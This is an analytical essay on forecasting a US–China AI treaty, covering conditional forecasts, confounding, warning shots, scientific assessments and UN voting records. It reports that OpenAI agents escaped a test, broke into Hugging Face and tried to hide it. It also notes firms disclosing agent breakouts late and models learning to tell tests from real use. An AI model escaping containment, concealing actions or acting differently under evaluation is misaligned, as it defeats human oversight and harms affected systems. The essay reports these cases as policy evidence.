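### Why 2% and 5% are so hard to tell apart

Metaculus' treaty question opened in March 2024 and closes in 2040. Only the part about a treaty before 2025 has resolved. Forecasters gave that about a 1% chance, and it resolved as no, which gave them a near-perfect Brier score of about 0.0001. Anyone who thought a treaty within ten months was absurd would have scored about as well. The next result will come in 2030, or earlier if there is a treaty, and by then many of these forecasters will have stopped forecasting.

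Forecasts with small probabilities take much longer to test. Suppose one forecaster gives 2% to each of 50 unrelated treaty proposals and another gives 5%. The chance that none of the proposals succeeds is 36% if the first forecaster is right and 8% if the second is. Fifty failures in a row, which might take decades to observe, would therefore favour the first forecaster by less than five to one. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a contest with *n* questions can't test calibration much below 5/*n*. By that rule, testing forecasts of 2% takes about 250 questions, and there aren't 250 comparable proposals for AI treaties.

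The difference between a 2% and a 5% estimate matters most when strong evidence arrives. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the first to 17% and the second to 34%. Two people who seemed to agree that a treaty was very unlikely would then disagree about whether governments should start preparing for one. Forecasters should give a range for probabilities this low and say which base rate it came from.

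### How forecasters have done so far

Most scored forecasts cover short periods. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison of human and AI forecasters, has resolved only a fraction of its questions, mostly those with the shortest horizons, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. Good Judgment sells the services of superforecasters, who lead the comparison, but the limitation it reports applies to evidence in its own favour.

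A longer test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025, and that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. This gives no reason to prefer a panel of specialists to one of good generalists, at least over three years. It is weak evidence about political forecasts for 2035 or 2040.

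Both groups may have underestimated progress in AI itself. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, and experts had given 24.6%. These figures come from a machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, so they need checking against the institute's report. They also leave out advances that didn't happen, so a forecaster who gave 90% to everything would score well on this measure.

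Forecasters who underestimate AI progress are not necessarily underestimating the chance of a treaty too. Faster progress could frighten governments into an agreement sooner than forecasters expect. It could also convince each government that it has too much to lose by stopping, or leave too little time for negotiators, who need years to settle a text. The thin forecasting record on AI questions justifies a wide range around the 16%, perhaps from 5% to 30%, but it does not show which end of that range is closer to the truth.

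## Forecasts of the form "if an AI incident happens, will a treaty follow?"

A *conditional forecast* is a probability for one event, assuming another happens. For example, a forecaster might give a US–China treaty on AI a 24% chance if a serious AI incident comes to light and a 13% chance if none does. These forecasts compare two groups of worlds that may differ in many ways besides the incident, so the 11-point gap may not be the incident's effect on the chance of a treaty. Estimating that causal effect requires comparing a world with the incident to the same world without it.

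### An incident with no effect

Suppose that incidents have no effect on treaties at all. Relations between the two countries will be either warm or cold, with equal chance. Treaties follow in 30% of warm worlds and 5% of cold ones, with or without an incident. Incidents come to light in 60% of warm worlds and 20% of cold ones, perhaps because governments on good terms tell each other about accidents. The figures are invented. In 200 such worlds, the results would be:

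| Relations | An incident comes to light | No incident comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 60 worlds, 18 treaties | 40 worlds, 12 treaties |
| Cold | 20 worlds, 1 treaty | 80 worlds, 4 treaties |
| All | 80 worlds, 19 treaties (24%) | 120 worlds, 16 treaties (13%) |

Both conditional forecasts are correct. News of an incident is evidence that relations are warm, and warm relations make a treaty more likely. Statisticians call this *confounding*, where a third factor influences both the condition and the outcome, so they are correlated even if neither affects the other. Publicising an incident would not change the chance of a treaty here, which would still be 30% if relations are warm and 5% if they are cold.

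Confounding can also hide a real effect. If companies took more risks and had more accidents in worlds where a treaty was already unlikely, a treaty might be less likely given an incident than without one, even if every incident made governments slightly more willing to negotiate.

Incidents do not receive publicity at random either. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) warns that media attention distorts the record of AI incidents and recommends automated tools to flag those that go viral but do little harm.

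### Getting closer to cause and effect

A forecaster can reduce confounding by choosing a condition that is close to random. An AI agent that escapes from a test probably chooses its targets without regard to diplomacy, so whether it breaks into a server in Shenzhen or in São Paulo reveals little about US–China relations. If the forecaster thinks a treaty is more likely after the Shenzhen break-in, most of the difference should come from the effect she expects the incident to have. This works only if both break-ins are equally likely to become public, and a Chinese victim might not disclose the break-in.

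It also helps to ask about an incident in the near future and an outcome soon after it. If the question is about an incident next month, the forecaster already knows how warm relations are, so the incident would reveal little about them. An incident "by 2035" could reveal a lot about the years in between. A short gap between the incident and the outcome also leaves less time for other events to affect the result. But treaties are slow, and almost nobody would expect one within six months of an incident, so a better outcome to ask about is an early step, such as both governments announcing within six months that they are negotiating a binding text.

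It also helps to ask forecasters for the mechanism. In the worked example, a forecaster asked to compare warm worlds with and without an incident would answer 30% both times, which would show that she expects the incident to have no effect. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, suggests taking the structure of someone else's model and filling in one's own probabilities. Doing so may reveal that two people who both say 24% disagree about every step.

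### Conditional questions that forecasters have answered

Eleven people who answered a pair of Metaculus questions gave a US–China AI treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and a 5% chance if it did neither. A government that forces out a Chinese app is probably already on bad terms with China, so the gap may reflect those relations more than any effect of a ban.

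The 5% forecast will never receive a score, because the site annulled that branch once the condition was met. Forecasters could have entered 50% without affecting their scores. The crowd's last forecast on Metaculus' *Will the United States government either ban TikTok or force a sale* was 99%, so by then forecasters had little reason to think carefully about the other branch. One branch of every such pair is annulled, so nobody can check the difference between the two forecasts. A site could test the surviving branches of many pairs for calibration, but forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still confounded, as the 24% and 13% in the worked example are.

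The condition was also easier to meet than it sounds. The question resolved yes on a ban or forced sale before 2025, presumably because of a law signed in April 2024, but President Trump was still extending the deadline for a sale in June 2025, according to Good Judgment Open's *Will ByteDance announce an agreement to sell TikTok* (2025).

A 2023 workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, came closer to asking whether an incident would lead to a treaty. About 20 people took part, and a typical question received five or six forecasts. The organisers defined a "moderate catastrophe" as a disaster that leads a head of state or senior minister from one of the UN Security Council's five permanent members to express concern publicly. This definition introduces confounding because it selects for worlds where governments are already paying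 attention.

One group at the workshop also wrote a story in which an incident leads to a treaty. Terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries, media coverage rallies governments behind a pause, and the United States leads talks on a ban on the largest training runs. China, which in the story is at least five years behind the United States and depends on foreign chips, resists at first but complies in return for access to computing power. The real American lead in late 2026 was far shorter, so even a forecaster who accepts the story's logic should doubt that the same incident would now produce the same treaty.

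The Forecasting Research Institute's method of ranking conditional questions, described earlier, scores each one by how much its answer would be expected to move a final estimate. If *p* is the forecaster's probability before she learns the answer and *q* is her probability afterwards, the size of the move is:

*q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))*

She works this out for a yes and for a no, then averages the two, weighting each by how likely that answer is. Dividing that average by the largest possible score gives the share of her uncertainty that she can expect the answer to remove.

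In the worked example, learning whether an incident has come to light would remove about 2% of the uncertainty about a treaty, and learning whether relations are warm would remove about 13%. The incident scores 2% even though it has no effect on the treaty. For comparison, in McCaslin and colleagues' study, where the final question was human extinction, a warning shot in which developers try to disable a power-seeking AI scored only 1.6% based on superforecasters' answers. The researchers did not require the links between questions to be causal, and their interviewers did not probe for causes. Their ranking is useful for deciding what to watch, but it can't show which events would cause a treaty.

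The top-scoring question for superforecasters, at 6.3%, combined large-scale deaths caused by AI with an ineffectual response. That condition would be partly circular in a treaty forecast, because an ineffectual response already suggests that governments did not agree on much.

The institute's panel has since estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, a condition that does not depend on anyone's reaction. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Assuming it happens, both groups gave it a 50% chance of coming by 2035 and 25% by 2031. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. The published highlights do not include the probability of a treaty afterwards, but the threshold would make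 a good condition for that question.

The Council on Foreign Relations survey asked experts more directly how an accident would affect governance. Brandt and Segal report that more than 70% thought a serious AI accident would make international governance more coherent by 2035, and only 9% expected a minimal effect. This is the best available evidence that specialists think warning shots affect governance, but it shows the direction of the expected effect, not its size. Someone who expected an accident to move governance from 32 to 35 on the survey's 100-point scale could have given the same answer as someone who expected a treaty. Over 60% also thought that a serious accident or the nationalisation of a leading lab would concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands, which could happen without any agreement between rivals. The survey closed a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so the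 responses don't reflect it.

### The warning-shot argument

In debates about AI, a *warning shot* is an incident serious enough to alarm people but short of a catastrophe. The argument is that a warning shot could lead to a treaty, as the Cuban missile crisis may have helped lead to the nuclear test ban. This argument has four premises: people see the incident, they attribute it to AI, rival governments draw the same lesson, and they respond together.

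Companies and governments have reasons to hide incidents. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that OpenAI and other firms disclosed some of their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) that Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". Reporting rules could help. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, as American laboratories must when an organism escapes containment. But such a rule would inform only one government, which might not tell its rival.

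Attribution can fail because an accident looks like an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche said it was unclear how Washington or Beijing would reassure the other if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. People may also blame one careless company rather than the technology. When investigators traced a "fleet" of agents to the Chinese company Tencent, its AI division said that the activity came from evaluations of other developers' models and that it had found no deliberate targeting.

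Even if everyone agrees on what happened, rivals may draw different lessons. One government may decide that AI is too dangerous to race over, and the other that its rival must be close to something powerful. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that warning shots will not slow a winner-takes-all race even if both sides understand the danger perfectly. In a simplified version of the model, a developer that deploys first gets *V − pD*, where *V* is the value of winning, *D* is the cost of a global catastrophe and *p* is its probability. A developer that waits while its rival deploys faces the same risk without the prize, so it gets *−pD*. The difference is *V*, however large *D* is. A scare that raises everyone's estimate of *D* therefore gives neither side a reason to wait. It also widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", in which rational developers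 deploy even though they expect a net loss.

This is a strong argument against expecting one side to stop alone, but it doesn't rule out a treaty. The cost of catastrophe cancels out only because the rival will deploy anyway. If an agreement could hold both sides back, each would get zero, which is better than *V − pD* whenever *pD* is larger than *V*. A scare would then increase what both sides gain from agreeing. Tan discusses an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable once the cost of a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first, and replies that it describes a world before the race has begun. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether two governments already racing can still make promises that the other believes. Tan proposes sharing the winner's prize or making developers liable for as much as 2*D*, the harm to both players.

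The premise that governments will respond together has the weakest support. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) credits high-profile incidents with shifting AI policy, but its examples are all domestic, including resistance to a discriminatory algorithm in Britain's visa system and a California law requiring bots to identify themselves. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says historical research is still needed on what makes a warning shot lead to effective change.

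A forecaster can give each premise a probability, assuming that the earlier ones hold, and multiply them. With invented figures of 80% for seeing the incident, 70% for attribution, 40% for a shared lesson and 30% for a joint response, the chance that an incident produces a joint response is about 7%, which may surprise someone who finds each premise plausible. Several incidents would make at least one joint response more likely, but a joint response could still fall well short of a treaty.

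### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity test, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony that about 1,200 of the roughly 10,000 agents in the test had joined a shared message board.

People saw this incident and attributed it to AI. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. In August OpenAI published its account and called the attack a "warning shot", according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI's agents had also breached an Australian government health data portal, as VOA noted, so the problem was already international.

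American politicians disagreed about the lesson, as did the American and Chinese governments. Trump told a technology conference in mid-September that fears about AI were "all a hoax". At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Republican Joni Ernst said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause". The Democrat Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would leave rogue agents uncontrolled.

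Most of the official response in the United States was domestic. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI on 10 September (Kapko 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*), and senators from both parties demanded information from the company (ABC News 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*). At the hearing, Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging inadequate safeguards and at least 80 security incidents. No court has tested the claims. The state seeks an injunction and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, far less than the liability that Tan thinks would slow a race.

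In November Trump's AI task force discussed standards for reporting incidents, but the administration announced no mandatory reporting. Senator Maggie Hassan was still urging Congress to pass AI safety legislation and planning hearings for the new Congress, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). Trump continued to reject a deliberate slowdown. "I don't mind guardrails", he told CBS News that month, but he did not want to put the country "in a deep second position".

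The closest thing to a joint response was the promise in September 2026 of a US–China incident channel. The attack may have helped, since rogue agents were an obvious reason to set one up. But relations were already warming in May, two months before the attack. This is the same confounding problem as in the worked example, because we can't observe whether the promise would have come without the attack.

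The lack of a treaty is equally weak evidence against the idea that warning shots lead to treaties. Suppose an optimist thinks an attack like this has a 10% chance of leading to a binding agreement within four months, while a sceptic thinks the chance is 1%. The optimist would then have given the actual result, no agreement, a 90% chance, and the sceptic 99%. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the optimist a 48% chance, down from 50%. The attack also caused no reported deaths and fell far below the institute's harm threshold, so it is weak evidence of how governments would respond to a disaster.

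### Capability thresholds as conditions

A condition can also be a *capability threshold*, a stated level of ability that an AI system reaches. At the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that leading labs could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. A forecaster might ask how likely a treaty is if that happens.

Confounding could work in the opposite direction. Cold relations may speed up AI development because each government pushes its companies to stay ahead. Suppose systems reach the threshold in 80% of cold worlds and 40% of warm ones. Suppose also that treaties are as common as before and that reaching the threshold doesn't affect them. The chance of a treaty is then 13% if systems reach the threshold and 24% if they don't, but this difference would not show that powerful AI makes governments less willing to agree.

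Which country crosses the threshold first also matters. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks with China. If a Chinese system crossed the threshold first, he might lose that confidence, so a good forecasting question would name the country.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to compare slow AI progress, where AI is a capable assistant, with rapid progress, where AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one. Forecasters explained that rapid progress leaves less time for policy to adapt. Having less time would also make a treaty harder to finish, although some forecasters expected smaller disasters to force governments to act first.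 The institute says its comparison only partly identifies the extra risk from rapid progress, and the same caution would apply to treaty forecasts.

Thresholds are also easier to miss than accidents. Gallego asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied "minus 12 months", because researchers had seen partly unintelligible reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before. Crossing a threshold can't serve as a warning shot if governments learn of it a year late. A forecasting question about a threshold therefore needs a public test that establishes when a system crossed it.

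## International scientific assessments as a sign of agreement to come

Rival governments are unlikely to respond together to a danger if they learn about it at different times and from different sources. An *international scientific assessment* can give them a common account of it. Experts from many countries review the research on a problem and tell governments what it shows and how sure they are. In 2026 there were two such assessments of AI, the International AI Safety Report and a scientific panel at the United Nations. Chinese and American experts worked on both, so these assessments might be early steps towards an agreement.

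An assessment could contribute to an agreement by settling facts. Negotiators discussing a ceiling on training compute would have less to argue about if they already agreed on an estimate of how fast AI systems are improving. An assessment can also supply definitions, which a treaty needs for terms such as "incident" or "loss of control". And its experts may become a standing group that governments know and can call on for technical work. Such a group may work for many years before negotiators use its results in a treaty. In 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference set up a group of seismologists to work out how to monitor nuclear tests worldwide. Negotiators built on the group's work in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996.

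### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, started the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It recommends no policies, but some of its findings matter for treaty design. For example, models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which is a problem for any agreement that relies on testing models before release.

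Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN nominated members of an advisory panel. The members gave "technical feedback only", and the writers had full discretion over the text, so a government could nominate someone without committing itself to any of its content.

China, India, Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom all nominated members. The United States did not, and Bengio confirmed that it had declined to back this edition, although it had backed the first. Britain's AI Security Institute ran the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and British and Indian ministers wrote forewords. The industry reviewers included the American developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese developers.

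### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, without a vote. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It reviews existing research and may not cover military AI, including questions such as human control over weapons.

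The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. UN bodies reviewed over 2,600 candidates, Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American objections, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Two members are American and two are Chinese. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

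The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first output, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, four months after the panel first met. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

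The panel presents its reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. All 193 member states were invited to the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. In the written consultations beforehand, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. If those rankings reflect what governments want, many governments value the process for reasons largely unrelated to limits on AI.

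The table compares the two designs with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the best-known assessment of this kind.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of governments in choosing experts | Nominate advisers, not writers | Appoint all 40 members from the Secretary-General's list | Nominate experts and elect the leadership |
| Final say over the text | Chair and writers | Panel members | Governments approve the summary for policymakers |
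| Frequency | Roughly yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with shorter briefs | Six to seven years |
| US government in 2026 | Declined to back it | Opposed the appointments | Not applicable to AI |

Governments disagreed about how independent the UN panel should be. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that his bloc wanted a modest link between governments and the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Independence makes the panel's findings more credible but also easier for governments to ignore, because no government has approved them. Oweke doubts that the panel will be as free from corporate influence as from government influence, since four of its members work mainly for large American technology companies.

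### Do experts bring states together?

The political scientist Peter Haas made the best-known argument that scientists can help rival governments reach agreement. Around 1990, he described *epistemic communities*, networks of specialists who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want governments to adopt. Politicians who face an unfamiliar technical problem may not know where their country's interests lie, so they ask specialists. If the specialists advising rival governments belong to the same community, those governments get similar advice. Haas's early case was pollution in the Mediterranean, where several coastal states were enemies. He found that the countries where marine scientists gained influence in government became the strongest supporters of regional controls. The ozone case also fits the theory, since chemists warned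 about ozone depletion 13 years before the Montreal Protocol.

A sceptic would reply that governments often commission reports to postpone decisions. In 1980 the US Congress set up a ten-year research programme on acid rain. For much of that decade the Reagan administration responded to Canadian requests for emission cuts by calling for more research, and the two countries did not sign an air quality agreement until 1991, 11 years after the programme was set up. The research was useful, but the programme was not a sign that an agreement was imminent.

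The existence of a scientific panel is weak evidence that an agreement is coming, because governments that want to delay one also have reasons to set up a panel. What governments do afterwards is more informative. If Haas's account holds for AI, we would expect specialists from the two assessments to start holding official posts or advising negotiators, and governments to repeat their conclusions even when these are inconvenient. We would expect governments that are stalling to praise each report and set no date for deciding anything.

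So far the evidence leans towards delay, because the planned talks are not scheduled to end in a decision on rules. The next Global Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs will then consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, as input to a UN review "and to further discussions".

AI specialists also do not yet form an epistemic community in Haas's sense, at least on catastrophic risk. After a former Anthropic employee said in September that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the UN panel, responded that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. An epistemic community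 also pursues a common policy, but both assessments are designed not to advocate one. The experts involved can still campaign for a policy elsewhere, but governments will then hear from individuals instead of a united profession.

### What outsiders can track

A count of participating governments can hide the most important change. The advisory panel had representatives from 30 countries in *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), an interim supplement to the Safety Report, and from 29 three months later. A forecaster would learn almost nothing from that drop without knowing which country had left, since the loss of the United States would matter far more than the loss of most others. Some governments also identify their representatives publicly. The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), for instance, names Australia's representative, a research director at its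 national science agency. A government that replaced a scientist with an arms control official might be preparing to negotiate.

Funding can also be tracked, at least at the UN, where the General Assembly's terms call for voluntary contributions to the panel and the Dialogue to be public. A contribution costs more than a nomination, but the sums would be tiny for the United States or China, so a refusal to pay would probably be more informative than a payment.

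*Line-by-line approval* is a more demanding commitment. Government delegates go through the IPCC's summary for policymakers sentence by sentence before publication, and a government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to deny it later. Neither AI assessment works this way, but that is weak evidence that governments are reluctant, because AI may change too quickly for such a slow process. The UN panel estimates that the software tasks AI agents can handle double in size every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, they would double about ten times during a six-year IPCC cycle. If Washington and Beijing agreed to approve even a short summary together, that would be a significant sign of agreement to come.

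A forecaster can also check whether official documents adopt an assessment's findings, but needs to establish which document drew on which. *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the panel's definition of AI to earlier wording from the OECD and the EU's AI Act, so a future treaty with a similar definition might not have taken it from the panel.

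Timing can also mislead. In September the panel warned in a brief on the Hugging Face attack that the traditional way of safeguarding AI was "unravelling". On the same day, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human direction and control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Diplomats normally settle such texts in advance, so the brief is unlikely to have caused the declaration.

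Agreement between the two assessments is not independent confirmation either. Both describe the same difficulty for policymakers, who need evidence before they act but may be too late if they wait for it. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the two assessments had helped views of AI risk converge across international forums. But Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, so their agreement partly reflects his influence.

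The last indicator is whether the stated uncertainty narrows from one edition to the next, though climate change suggests that this is a poor guide to treaties. In 1990 the IPCC thought it would take a decade or more to detect human-caused warming unequivocally, and governments signed a framework convention two years later. In 2021 it called human influence "unequivocal", yet under the Paris Agreement each country still chooses its own target. Editions of the Safety Report are also hard to compare, because the 2026 edition covers fewer subjects than the first. A forecaster would have to compare their findings on the same question, such as how long a task an AI agent can reliably complete.

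### Two questions to forecast

*Will the next full edition of the International AI Safety Report have an adviser nominated by the US government?*

The question covers the first full edition published in 2027 (UTC). It resolves according to the contributor list in that edition and the membership list on the report's website. American writers and company reviewers do not count, nor do Americans appointed by international organisations. If no full edition appears in 2027, the question is annulled.

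A US nomination should raise a forecast of a US–China agreement only modestly. Washington declined to back the 2026 edition in February but agreed to a dialogue with Beijing three months later, so it evidently doesn't need a shared assessment to start talking. In an invented example, a forecaster might put the chance of a US nomination at 40% if a binding agreement is coming and 25% if none is. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.6, so a nomination would raise a 15% estimate of an agreement to 22%, and the lack of one would lower it to about 12%.

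*Will governments agree on a UN text that attributes a specific finding about AI safety to the scientific panel?*

The text must come from the consultations that follow the second Global Dialogue, and the UN must publish it by 30 September 2028. It must name the panel and state the finding, for example that safeguards are falling behind capabilities. Language that only "welcomes" or "takes note of" a report does not count. A summary that the co-chairs issue on their own authority does not count either, because governments need not consent to it. If governments have not agreed on a text by the deadline, the answer is no.

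The United States could let such a text pass and then publicly reject the finding, and the question would still resolve as yes. A companion question should therefore cover whether the United States and China both accepted the text without a reservation about that finding. It is more useful for forecasting an agreement between the two countries.

### Does it help to record disagreement?

Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically between now and 2030. That range excludes very little, so governments with opposite policies can both cite their report in support.

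Suppose, using invented figures, that a joint limit on training would do each government 10 units of harm however fast AI progresses. The limit would prevent no harm if progress slows, 5 units if it continues at the current rate, and 60 if it accelerates.

| | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First government's probabilities | 30% | 50% | 20% | 14.5 |
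| Second government's probabilities | 50% | 45% | 5% | 5.25 |

The first government should accept the limit and the second should refuse it, although neither has contradicted the report. An assessment with agreed probabilities would make it harder for them to pick numbers that suit them. The 2026 edition takes a step toward this by drawing on scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. But forcing experts to agree on one number could produce false precision, and a government that disliked the number might reject the whole report.

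The two governments could also use a recorded disagreement to design a different kind of treaty, in which they agree now on a limit that would take effect only if progress accelerated. Each would then give up 10 units only if the limit prevents 60 units of harm, so both would gain despite their different probabilities. They would need a measure of acceleration that both trusted, which an assessment could supply.

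The limit might start too late, and a government that was ahead when progress accelerated would also have the strongest reason to break its promise. The wide range is therefore compatible with a treaty, but it favours one with an agreed trigger over one with an immediate ceiling.

### Liu Chong's proposal for shared risk terms

At the end of September 2026, Liu Chong, a researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), proposed that China and the United States begin their AI dialogue by agreeing on what their terms mean. CICIR has ties to China's Ministry of State Security. According to the Korean journalist 최, in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, who credits the *South China Morning Post*, Liu wants common criteria for when an AI system's autonomy becomes dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop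 training. Under his proposal, the two countries would not have to share technology or adopt the same industrial policy. Liu appears to be the arms control specialist whose account of unofficial talks with Americans was translated in Liu (2024), *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*.

The two governments promised an incident channel without saying publicly which incidents it would cover, and the proposal addresses that gap. The governments could both use the word "incident" for months and discover only in a crisis that they meant different things by it.

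Other Chinese specialists have turned to the Safety Report for common terms. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, suggested organising the dialogue around the report's three categories of risk, but it described the first, "malicious use", as "misuse by nonstate actors". This wording makes the category easier for two governments to discuss because it excludes anything they might do themselves.

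Similar vocabulary is also not entirely new. Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found common ground in how the two countries describe AI's risks and approach governance. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to an official joint definition than to further resemblance between separate documents. Liu's proposal comes from a researcher at a state-linked institute, so it is neither of these, but it is a sign that someone close to the Chinese government thinks definitions are worth negotiating. It would be a much better sign if an American official took up the proposal.

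If Beijing did adopt Liu's approach, shared criteria for incidents would make a working hotline more likely, but a fixed ceiling on training compute might become less likely. Such a ceiling is a red line, and Liu argues against abstract "red lines" and prefers responses that change with the risk. His approach would fit better with a limit that takes effect only when both governments agree that the danger has grown.

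## United Nations votes on AI as a measure of where states stand

Governments usually keep their instructions to negotiators secret, but they vote in public at the United Nations. Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, which has adopted a series of non-binding resolutions on AI since 2023. A draft normally goes first to a committee of all the members, such as the First Committee (disarmament) or the Second Committee (economic questions), and then to the full Assembly for a second decision, often in December.

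### The voting record

The table shows the positions of six governments. Reports of UN votes often name only the states that opposed a text or abstained, so some entries are inferences. "Yes?" means the state was not among the named opponents or abstainers, so it either voted yes or was absent. "Not no" means only the opponents are known, and the state was not one of them. "No?" is based on objections the government or its bloc raised.

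| Date | Subject | Yes–no–abstain | US | China | Russia | UK | France | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Trustworthy AI for development (US draft) | No vote | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| July 2024 | Help with building AI capacity (Chinese draft) | No vote | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| August 2025 | Terms of the scientific panel | No vote | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| December 2025 | Military AI | 167–5–5 | No | Yes? | No | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? |
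| December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 118–9–44 | No | Not no | No | No | No | Not no |
| December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | No | Abstained | No | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? |
| February 2026 | Members of the scientific panel | 117–2–2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? |
| October 2026 (First Committee) | Autonomous weapons | 163–5–unconfirmed | No | Not no | No | Not no | Not no | Not no |
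| November 2026 (Second Committee) | Civilian AI (Russian draft) | 79–57–42 | No? | Yes | Yes | No? | No? | Yes |

The results for December 2025 come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and those for October 2026 from Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reports that nuclear-armed states either opposed the text on nuclear command or abstained, so China and India probably abstained. The First Committee's 2026 results on military AI and nuclear command are unconfirmed, as are any AI votes in the full Assembly that December.

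Sources disagree on how many states abstained on Russia's draft. Russia's deputy ambassador said 42, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией*, but EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, citing a UN press release. The counts of 79 votes in favour and 57 against are undisputed.

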